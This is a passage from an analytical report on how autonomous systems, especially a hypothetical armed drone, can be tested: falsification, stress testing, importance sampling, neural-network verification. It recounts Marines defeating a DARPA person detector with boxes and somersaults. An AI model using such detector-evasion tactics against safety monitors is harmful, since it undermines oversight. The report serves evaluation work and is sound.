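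These methods work because each robot is a copy of a template with a short list of possible states and actions. Civilian drivers have no such template, so a proof that assumes vehicles either stop or drive on would not cover a driver who gets out and waves a shirt at the drone.

### Ranges that nobody can state

In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch call a public, unstructured environment an "open context". They argue that nobody can write out its full range, because it has infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, and because new ones appear after the product is on sale. They conclude that a complex system in such a setting can never be free of all risk, and that its makers have to keep validating it for as long as people use it.

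They add that the relevant range depends on the machine. Metal structures affect a car with radar, while heat may not matter until engineers fit a thermal sensor. If the drone's makers add a thermal camera, testers also have to consider engine temperature, sun-warmed rocks and campfires.

In an open context, a coverage figure can become out of date. Suppose testers try the drone against all five types of decoy known in March and correctly report 100% coverage. If the enemy introduces a sixth type in June, the reported 100% covers only the five older types. Testers can't correct the figure by allowing for future types, because they don't know how many there will be.

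### Adversaries and new missions

Besides making a known condition more common, an enemy can look for conditions that testers missed. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a well-known example from a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a system that was learning to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the sensor and touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

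WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) repeats the story, but it too relies on the book, whose source is Phil Root, a DARPA official. The evidence is one official's recollection of a small trial. Six days of walking is also very little training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, and a current detector might well notice a moving box.

The trial is still instructive because the Marines chose their approach after learning what the machine was for. Suppose one approach in 10,000 defeats a better detector. Testers who choose approaches at random would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but an enemy who finds it by luck or insight can use it every time. Engineers can add somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad can try something else.

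Friendly forces can also change a variable's limits by using a system in new ways. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out techniques for using the same bomb. The Department expects commanders to adapt autonomous systems in similar ways, such as sending a surveillance aircraft that relies on GPS into a war where the enemy jams GPS. Skilled people made the GBU-12's new use work, but much of the adaptation in an autonomous system has to come from the software, and testers have to show whether it can cope. Commanders may use a system in a new situation that it can't handle, or leave it unused in one that it would have handled well.

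Testing can make a system worse at missions outside the test area. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that engineers train on data from many environments but field-test only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust it to do better in those tests, they may fit it more closely to European conditions, and its performance in the tropics may fall without anyone noticing.

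### Learning in use and other machines

Some systems can keep learning after approval, so test results describe them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense says that this is not yet widespread, and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This helps in the woods but could make the vehicle refuse to cross a ploughed field. The Department also warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new lessons gradually replace the original training. A system that spends months in common situations may lose its ability to handle a rare and important one.

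In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to United Nations weapons talks, Wallach (2016) went further and called retesting systems that constantly learn "impossible". This is too strong as a general rule, because engineers can restrict how much a system may change. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes one way to do this. Engineers first verify a controller on a list of scenarios and record m, its smallest distance from any obstacle. They also need a limit L on how far its path can shift for each unit of change in its internal settings. They then accept a new version only if its settings are less than m / L away from the verified ones.

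If the closest approach is 2 metres and L is 40 metres per unit, any change smaller than 0.05 units is safe. Engineers always measure the change from the original version, so many small changes can't add up to a large one. But the guarantee covers only the scenarios on the list. A drone that needed to learn a lot about a new kind of camouflage might also have to change by much more than 0.05 units.

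Other machines can change the drone's environment even if the drone stays the same. Ten kinds of autonomous machine on a battlefield form 45 pairs, and a software update to one kind alters nine of them. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, suggest that pedestrians and drivers may also adjust, by keeping further away from robots than from other people or by treating them less considerately. Traffic data from before the robots arrived would then poorly predict traffic around them.

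### Instructions in ordinary language

Harel and colleagues imagine a factory delivery vehicle whose usual route is blocked, and a worker who tells it to "use the handicap ramp behind building C". Testers can't list every such instruction a machine might receive. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Most are nonsense, but a speaker can always add another condition to a sensible instruction, so instructions have no maximum length.

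Language also has no useful measure of distance between instructions. "Attack if the road is clear" and "attack unless the road is clear" differ by one word but mean opposite things. Two orders can also mean the same thing with hardly a word in common. Testers therefore can't assume that a machine that understands one instruction will understand others that look similar.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently language models handle close variants of easy questions. They wrote 136 families of four questions, changing details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture but keeping the logic the same. They asked 18 models each of the 544 questions six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four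 times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences in full consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but by 29.4 points on full consistency (63.0% against 92.4%).

If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. This clustering makes it harder to generalise from a few variants. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family, they were usually confined to one of the four versions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. Models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three in a combined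 11 of 324.

The results don't show how often a language model would misunderstand a real order. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for easy questions in general. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Individual volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody checked whether they would be consistent over 16 tries.

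The study also used single questions, with no tools and no machine to control. A drone that took spoken orders would have to combine them with its camera images and act on both for half an hour, so there would be more chances for error. Armed forces are already interested in such models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a US system from Scale AI, as demonstrated for command, targeting and summarising reports.

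### Does physics set the limits anyway?

A sceptic could reply that nothing in the drone's square is infinite. The square covers 100 million square metres, so if each vehicle takes up at least ten of them, it can hold at most 10 million vehicles. Wind has a maximum speed, the mission lasts 30 minutes, and the camera can produce only a finite number of different images. On this view, every range is finite or has known ends, and calling a range "unbounded" makes the problem sound impossible when it is only very difficult.

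The sceptic is right that the word is often used loosely, and in some cases physics does solve the problem. It limits both how strong the wind can be and how quickly the wind can push the drone off course. A grid requires both limits. Controlling the surroundings can have a similar effect, as with the assembly-line robot that Leahy and colleagues describe.

But a limit helps testers only if it is small enough to use. Describing ten million vehicles with five numbers each takes 50 million variables, and the number of different images a one-megapixel greyscale camera with 256 shades can produce is 2.4 million digits long. Testers can also learn little from physics about how a classifier's answer changes when someone throws a net over a tractor, or how a language model's answer changes when a speaker rephrases an order. For these inputs, testers have no limit on how quickly the answer can change,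 and knowing the input's range doesn't give them one.

The mission is a weaker limit than physics, because people can change it. A tester who relied on the GBU-12's original mission would have had no reason to test it against a moving target.

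## Can a search for failures stand in for full coverage?

Testers who cannot cover every condition can still look for the ones that make a system fail. If the drone almost attacks a tractor in one simulated field, the next run should probably use a slightly different version of that field, not a random new one. Search software automates this choice. It can find failures in far fewer runs than unguided testing, but when it finds none, testers have a harder time saying what they have learned.

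### Steering towards a failure

In falsification, testers state a requirement that a computer can check. They score each simulated run by how close it came to breaking it, and an optimiser uses the scores to choose the next run. The search ends when a run breaks the requirement or the testers have no time left.

Suppose the drone must never attack a tractor, and it attacks any object whose match with the learned pattern of an armoured vehicle reaches 0.80. The distance to failure is 0.80 minus the highest match score that the tractor gets during the run. A simple optimiser makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the distance shrinks:

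| Run | Scene | Highest match | Distance to failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tractor in the open, sun at 60° | 0.35 | 0.45 | starting point |
| 2 | Run 1 plus a net over the tractor | 0.58 | 0.22 | keep |
| 3 | Run 2 plus heavy dust | 0.41 | 0.39 | discard |
| 4 | Run 2 with the sun at 5° | 0.74 | 0.06 | keep |
| 5 | Run 4 with half the tractor hidden | 0.83 | −0.03 | drone attacks |

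If the system attacks only when this combination of net, low sun and partial hiding occurs, and each factor has four levels, it would take an average of 64 runs of random scenes with a tractor to encounter the combination.

The optimiser may also have been wrong to discard dust, which made the tractor look less like a tank under a high sun. Under a low sun, dust produces glare and might have made the tractor look more like a tank. An optimiser that only builds on its best scene so far may never try dust and a low sun together, so most practical methods use some of their runs to explore other scenes.

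Elimelech and colleagues built a falsifier of this kind and tested it on their example of a car on a track with obstacles. A neural network steers the car using lidar scans, which measure distances with laser light. The search looks for positions of three round obstacles that make the car crash. It simulates a full drive with a random layout and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose one of the layouts already tried. In the most efficient version, the software chooses the layout that came closest to a crash 80% of the time. Otherwise, it generates a random layout and chooses the existing one most similar to it, which pushes the search into less explored areas.
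2. Move a random selection of the obstacles by random amounts.
3. Find the first moment at which the car's sensor would have noticed the change, and simulate the drive again from there. Everything before that moment stays the same.
4. Measure the smallest gap between the car and an obstacle or the edge of the track, and stop if the car has crashed.

Elimelech and colleagues compared this with random layouts and two established optimisers: a genetic algorithm, which merges and alters the most promising layouts, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to predict the scores of untried layouts. They ran each method 20 times and counted how often the simulation called the neural network, since those calls take up much of the computing time.

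| Method | Average layouts tried before a crash | Average neural-network calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| New method without guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| New method, always building on the nearest miss | 116 | 5,503 |
| New method, 80% nearest miss and 20% exploring | 89 | 4,524 |

The best version needed 61% fewer calls than random testing. Some of this reduction came from simulating only part of each drive, which explains why even the unguided version used fewer calls than Bayesian optimisation while trying more layouts.

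The small differences in the table mean little. With random layouts, the number of tries before a crash has a standard deviation about as large as its average, so an average over 20 searches has a standard error of roughly 40 layouts. The drop from 182 to 89 is more convincing. But the car crashed fairly often, in about one random layout in 182, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform if only one layout in a million caused a crash. It also used a single simulated car and always three obstacles, although the method allows any number.

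### Finding the most likely failure

A falsifier can return a failure that hardly matters. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that crash, so finding it tells the engineers little. Their method searches for the most likely way for the system to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

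maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)  
subject to sₜ ∈ E

Each s is the state of the simulation at one time step, and each a is something the environment does, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's step. P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions.

Suppose the drone will leave its search square if three strong gusts hit it in a row, or if a mild crosswind continues for ten steps. Each gust has a probability of 1 in 100 and each step of crosswind 1 in 2, so the combined probability is one in a million for the gusts and about one in 1,000 for the crosswind. Adaptive stress testing should report the crosswind because it is more likely, even though it looks less dramatic.

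The search uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Here the software controls the disturbances, and its reward depends on how likely they were and whether the system failed. The software doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues show that controlling the random-number generator is enough, because the same random numbers reproduce the same run. The software can therefore replay the start of a promising run exactly and then try different disturbances.

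Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. They searched simulated encounters between two or three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported their findings to the developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. After engineers retrain the drone to ignore milk tankers, its testers could similarly search for objects that the new version attacks but the old one ignored.

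The choice of learning algorithm affects which failures a search finds. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, found likelier failures than a tree search did, and did so more efficiently. A tester who used only the tree search could therefore underestimate how easily the car can fail.

The method also needs a probability for every disturbance. Engineers can estimate these for wind and sensor noise, but they have much less evidence for nets on tractors, which the enemy controls.

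### Boundaries and variations

Boundary testing looks for the conditions at which a system's behaviour switches. The Department of Defense recommends using software to search a simulation for conditions where the output changes rapidly, partly because those conditions are good candidates for real-world tests.

Suppose the drone recognises most tanks when visibility is 5 km and misses most when it is 500 m. Testers can find where this changes by trying the midpoint, 2,750 m, and keeping whichever half contains the change. Doing this nine times narrows the range to less than 9 m, provided that they run enough passes at each point to average out chance. But halving works only if the two ends of the range give different results. It would have missed the failure caused by the gun barrel's shadow, because the drone recognised tanks when the sun was either lower or higher than when the failure occurred.

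Automatic domain randomisation, a technique from the training of machine-learning models, generates many variations of a scene by changing the lighting, weather, terrain and positions of objects, as well as characteristics of the machine itself, such as sensor noise. Because it doesn't steer towards failure, testers can use it to see how often a known failure recurs when conditions change. If the drone attacks the half-hidden tractor in 150 of 200 variations, the failure doesn't depend on one exact arrangement. A quirk of the simulated lighting may be the cause if it attacks in only one. The Department warns that testers need expert knowledge to choose realistic ranges for the variations.

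### Making rare hazards common

A falsifier's results don't show how often a system fails, because the optimiser deliberately chooses bad conditions. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. Testers make a hazard more common in simulation, then reduce the weight of each resulting failure to compensate:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × F(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, P(xᵢ) is the probability of run i under real conditions, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered simulation. F(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

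Suppose a bus pulls up beside the target in one mission in 1,000, and the drone wrongly goes ahead with the attack in 20% of those missions. The true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated missions, testers would expect ten buses and two failures, too few for a good estimate. If they make a bus appear in half of the missions, they can expect 5,000 buses and 1,000 failures. Each of those failures has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is:

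1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002

The estimate is again one in 5,000, but its standard error is about 3% of the rate instead of about 70%. Ordinary simulation would need more than 5 million runs to be this precise.

The gain applies only to the hazard that testers chose. A run without a bus has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2. If the drone attacked a tractor in one of the 5,000 runs without a bus, that failure would double the estimated failure rate. The estimate also depends on the operational profile. If buses appear in one mission in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the true rate is ten times higher.

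Engineers have used this approach on self-driving cars for several years. In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported training simulated drivers to challenge the car under test. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles, the team cut the long uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the dangerous moments, such as another driver running a red light. In trials with a real car on a track and simulated traffic, the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

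Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, proposed a safety test for outside evaluators that includes a related method. At each moment, the software multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle might make by the chance that it would cause a crash. It makes the most threatening vehicle more likely to do something dangerous, while the others behave normally. The weight of a complete drive is the product of the probability ratios at every step.

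The evaluators cannot see inside the car's software, so they estimate the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. This is a weakness if the car has trouble with situations that people handle easily, because the evaluators would rate those situations as safe and would not make them more common in the test. Such situations may matter a lot, since Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. They therefore add a separate test of basic driving skills in predefined scenarios.

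### What the Michigan search found

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system drove about 3,500 simulated laps of the Mcity track among human-like traffic and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers in Michigan.

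The laps also exposed faults that nobody had programmed the test to look for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to the car, the car tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The team reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. The car also stopped in the middle of a junction for a vehicle facing a red light, because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting where other vehicles would go. The developers had already listed this limitation in the manual.

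Autoware passed only six of the 14 tests of basic skills, and some of its failures were easy to miss. It crashed in 2.6% of the runs that tested left turns across oncoming traffic. A tester who picked ten of those runs at random would have had about a 77% chance of seeing no crash.

These results are good evidence that the method finds faults, but Autoware was not a hard test of its efficiency. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so ordinary simulation would also have produced crashes fairly quickly. A car as safe as an average human driver would crash about once every 333,000 miles. Importance sampling would help much more with such a car, but the car might also fail in ways that the model of a human driver doesn't predict.

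### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a falsifier tries 3,000 scenes and the drone never attacks a tractor. The rule of three would put the failure rate in simulation below one in 1,000 if testers had drawn those scenes independently from the mix of conditions in real use. The rule doesn't apply here because the optimiser chose each scene based on earlier scores. Lee and colleagues point out that falsification generally cannot prove that no failure exists, whereas formal proof can do so for a mathematical model of the system.

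Finding no failures can still be encouraging after a strong search, but it means little after a short one. In the obstacle-track experiment, a test of 50 random layouts would have produced no crash about 76% of the time, even though the car had a serious weakness.

A poor scoring rule can make a long search useless. The tractor's match score doesn't change when a family shelters behind it, so the score doesn't steer an optimiser towards scenes with people in them. If the score stays near zero until it jumps above 0.80, it doesn't show how close a test is to a failure, and the optimiser does little better than random testing. The search also covers only the variables that testers chose. A search over the drone's 20 factors could run for a year without trying a cardboard box, because none of the factors describes one.

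Testers can check how well a search finds failures by running it on software with a known fault. For example, they could run it on the old version of the drone's software, which attacked milk tankers, and count how many runs it takes to find that failure. If it usually takes 500, then 5,000 clean runs on the new version are fairly good evidence against a similar fault, but weaker evidence against other kinds. If the search never finds the failure in the old version, a clean result on the new one is very weak evidence of safety.

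### How closely does the simulator match reality?

The results of a search describe the simulated system in the simulated world. The Michigan team adjusted how often its simulated drivers make mistakes, such as overlooking a nearby vehicle, to bring the simulated crashes into line with real crash statistics. The close match between its simulated human drivers (2.93 crashes per million miles) and real ones in Michigan crash records (3.00) is therefore weaker evidence of realism than it looks. The team had no real data against which to check the simulated traffic's density, speed or waiting times at lights.

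The match also concerns human drivers, not Autoware. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of surrounding objects, so their crash rate leaves out any mistakes the car would have made in detecting or identifying them. A car that kept relabelling a pedestrian, as Uber's did in Tempe, could have done well in this test.

The team then put Autoware in a real car on the Mcity track and surrounded it with virtual traffic, again bypassing perception. The car had several kinds of crash, as it had in simulation. But the team did not report a crash rate for the track, so these laps don't show whether 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles is too high or too low for the real car.

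A Tesla passed all ten of its track tests, in which a dummy vehicle turned across its path or a dummy child crossed the road. Autoware, a different driving system, had crashed in 56% and 79% of the corresponding simulated runs, so comparing the results doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Ten passes are also compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

The Department of Defense lists several causes of what it calls the "reality gap". A simulator may leave out uncertainties or interactions that occur in the real world. Simulated sensor readings may differ from real ones, and making them more accurate takes more computing power. Running a simulation faster than real time can also reduce realism, because some decision-making software works properly only in real time.

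The Department's remedy is to check large batches of simulated tests against a few realistic ones, comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. For example, a drone might recognise 80% of tanks on average both in simulation and in the field. But if its simulated rate is always close to 80% while its real rate swings between 60% and 100% from day to day, the simulator is missing something that varies in the field.

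Suppose the simulated drone attacks the half-hidden tractor in 30% of passes. Testers then fly 20 real passes with the missile disabled, and the drone never tries to attack. If the simulator were right, the chance of seeing no attempts in 20 passes would be 0.7²⁰, or less than one in 1,000. The testers would conclude that the simulator is wrong about this scene, and might trace the error to the way it draws nets.

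The opposite error, in which the simulated drone ignores a tractor that the real one would attack, is more dangerous and harder to catch, because the search will not flag the scene for a real flight. Testers can reduce the risk by flying the real drone in a random sample of the scenes that the simulator rates as safe. Thirty flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the real drone fails in less than about 10% of those scenes. That limit is weak, but it holds even if the simulator's predictions are wrong.

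### Is efficient search enough?

Sparrow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that efficient search for trouble spots would be one key to dealing with enormous state spaces, but "may not be sufficient". Later results support both points. The Michigan search found a roundabout fault that depended on the exact positions of two moving vehicles. A list of standard scenarios, or a covering array built from one, could easily have missed it. A good search can be more useful for finding faults to repair than broad coverage that rarely comes near a failure.

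The decision to approve a system, however, depends on the failures that remain. Sparrow and colleagues call for techniques for determining when testers have explored the state space adequately. Falsification and adaptive stress testing don't do this. Importance sampling gives a failure rate with a margin of error, but the margin covers only chance variation within the simulation.

Testers also have to decide what to do about the failures they find. Sparrow and colleagues distinguish problems that nobody can fix, problems that engineers can reduce only by making something else worse, and problems that a better design would solve. If the drone attacks the half-hidden tractor because its threshold is too low, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would prevent the attack but also make the drone miss more tanks. If the cause is a lack of training pictures of tractors under nets, more pictures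 might reduce both mistaken attacks and missed tanks. The attack looks the same from outside in either case, but the internal records Sparrow and colleagues recommend could help testers identify the cause.

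## What can formal proof and runtime safeguards guarantee?

A failure may exist even if a search finds none. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design against a precise specification. It can establish whether the design meets that specification for every input in a stated range, including untested inputs. Runtime assurance uses a separate, simpler mechanism to monitor the system in use and intervene when it nears a set limit. Both can give strong guarantees about where the drone flies, but much weaker ones about what it attacks.

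### Following a range through a network

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, so a verifier (a program that looks for proofs) can work with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a neuron that receives two inputs, a and b, and computes max(0, 2a − b). It outputs 2a − b if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a is between 0.4 and 0.6, and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, and highest in the opposite case:

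2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5  
2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

Every possible output therefore lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Two calculations cover all of the infinitely many pairs of a and b in these ranges. The verifier passes the ranges from one layer to the next until it reaches the network's final scores. If the lowest possible score for "tractor" is above the highest possible score for "tank", no input in the starting range can make the network call the tractor a tank.

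This method, interval analysis, gives ranges that are too wide when neurons share inputs. Suppose another neuron computes max(0, 2a + b), which lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from it. Interval analysis puts the difference between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. But the difference is (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The calculated range is three times too wide because reaching its ends would require a to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other. If the specification requires a positive difference, the network meets it, but interval analysis can't prove that. The error also compounds, so if each of six layers made the ranges three times too wide, the final range would be 729 times too wide.

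Verifiers can avoid much of this by keeping a formula in a and b for each neuron, so that shared terms cancel. This is harder when a neuron's input z can be either negative or positive, because its output, max(0, z), bends at zero. If z lies between −1 and 3, the verifier can bound the output between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3, and the lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. These lines keep the formulas simple but allow some impossible values. At z = 0, for example, the upper line allows an output of 0.75, although the neuron outputs 0.

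The slope of the lower line is adjustable, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers, searches for the slopes that give the tightest final bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, if the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into cases, such as z below zero and z above zero. Within each case the neuron follows a straight line, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. Splitting on fifty neurons could produce about a million billion cases, but the verifier can drop a whole group of cases as soon as its bounds prove the property for that group.

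### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Each question in the competition consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The 13 programs had to prove the property or produce an input that broke it. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that are set in training. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied with the task:

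| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | Suitable advice over ranges of five flight measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Sensible predictions as sensor readings vary | 62 of 62 |
| Draw a vehicle at a requested distance | 500,000–68 million | Estimated distance close to the requested one | 20 of 21 |
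| Sort small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after tiny changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

Progress on the aircraft networks has been fast. When researchers first studied these questions, each took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs answered all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

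The properties for image networks are narrow. A typical one starts from a single photograph and requires the label to stay the same if no colour value changes by more than 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A small photograph with 3,072 colour values has up to 3³⁰⁷² such variants. A proof covers them all, but they would all look like the original to a person. Another set of properties concerned a camera that moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a gust that pushes the drone 20 metres moves its camera two million times as far.

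Larger tolerances are possible, but they reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make proofs easier. One labelled 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, but for only 66.0% of the photographs could a verifier prove that the label was correct and would survive changes of up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes four times as large, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

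How far a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from one unfinished program, but the winner made one too. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so an answer very close to a boundary may depend on the machine. The organisers want verifiers to eventually write out their proofs so that separate software can check them.

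### Computational limits

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network, whose neurons compute max(0, z), satisfies a property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every such network.

One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "p or q or not r", holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network has one such neuron for each clause and a few more to exclude values between 0 and 1, so the clause neurons can all output 0 together exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could verify every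 ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and practical networks can be much easier to verify. Each aircraft network has 300 neurons, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, yet the best verifiers can check these networks in under two minutes.

Researchers used to have a stronger reason to expect verification to be slow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the hardest 3-SAT puzzles take exponential time, and because these puzzles translate compactly into ReLU networks, verifying the hardest networks would have taken exponential time too. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, with a proof checked in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and results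 that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The NP-completeness proof still stands because it never relied on the hypothesis. Neither refutation provides a fast verifier, since an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be far too slow, and translating a large network into a 3-SAT puzzle can make the problem much bigger.

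Verifying the whole drone is harder than verifying one network. The drone is what engineers call a hybrid system, because it moves continuously while its software switches between modes such as searching, attacking and returning. No program can decide, for every hybrid system, whether it will ever reach a given state, such as a position outside the search square. This problem is undecidable because a hybrid system can simulate a general-purpose computer, and no program can decide, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop.

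Verifiers work around this by calculating a set that is certain to contain every state the system can reach. If the set stays inside the square, so does the drone. If part of the set lies outside, the drone may still be safe, but the verifier hasn't proved it.

In some cases engineers can prove that a system is safe for an unlimited period with two checks. They define a region of states, then prove that every state in it is safe and that one step from any of them stays in the region. A system that starts in the region can then never leave it. The competition had 12 questions of this kind, about control tasks with up to six variables. The winner proved the property for six and found counterexamples for the other six.

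### Proofs hold for a model

A proof that the drone can't leave its square might assume that the wind never exceeds 15 m/s. In a stronger wind the proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the flight. Engineers can add the variables they know about to the model, but Leahy and colleagues point out that modelling an unknown aspect of the environment is inherently impossible. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of American workshops, therefore asks engineers to state what their evidence does not guarantee and how sensitive that evidence is to a change of setting.

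The mismatch can be in the machine itself. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 formal requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and how hard. They checked some by proof and others with monitors while the robot ran. Some requirements seemed satisfactory in simulation, but trials on a physical test rig then revealed hardware limitations that affected them.

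The gap is larger when engineers try to specify what the drone may attack. They can express position and wind speed as numbers, but they have no agreed formal definition of a military vehicle that would separate images of one from all other images. If they had one, they could use it in place of the classifier. Instead, they take photographs that people have already labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to each one. The proof doesn't cover a tank photographed from a new angle. It also doesn't show that the answer is correct, since a verifier could equally prove that a network will keep classifying a particular milk tanker as a tank.

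Engineers may be able to get round this limit with the networks that draw a vehicle at a requested distance. If a network generates pictures from a few numbers, engineers can prove something about every picture it can draw, not only about slight variations of one photograph. In the competition, though, another network estimated the distance in each picture, so a proof established only that its estimates matched the distances requested from the first network. If the first network wrongly drew dust as a harmless grey haze, the proof would be based on that mistake.

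Even a perfect description of appearance would be incomplete, because two identical-looking lorries can have different status under the laws of war if one carries shells and the other flour. The cargo may not be visible from the air. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

The parts of a specification also have to fit together. Leahy and colleagues give the example of the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Seeing involves sensor signals, deciding involves objects and rules, and stopping involves forces and distances. Engineers may be able to verify each stage in its own terms, but they find it much harder to carry a guarantee from one stage to the next. Even if the Uber car in Tempe had had verified braking for pedestrians, it could still have hit the woman, because its software never classified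 her as a pedestrian.

Proof therefore works best on the rules that surround a learned component. Farrell and colleagues write that explicit, rule-based software is often easier to verify, while machine learning tends to scale better. In one of their cases, researchers checked a domestic robot's high-level rules with a model checker, a program that goes through every state of a finite model. The drone's engineers could similarly prove that the software never releases a weapon outside the square, after 30 minutes, or when the match score is below 0.80, but they could not prove that an object with a score of 0.83 is a tank.

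### A monitor with a simple fallback

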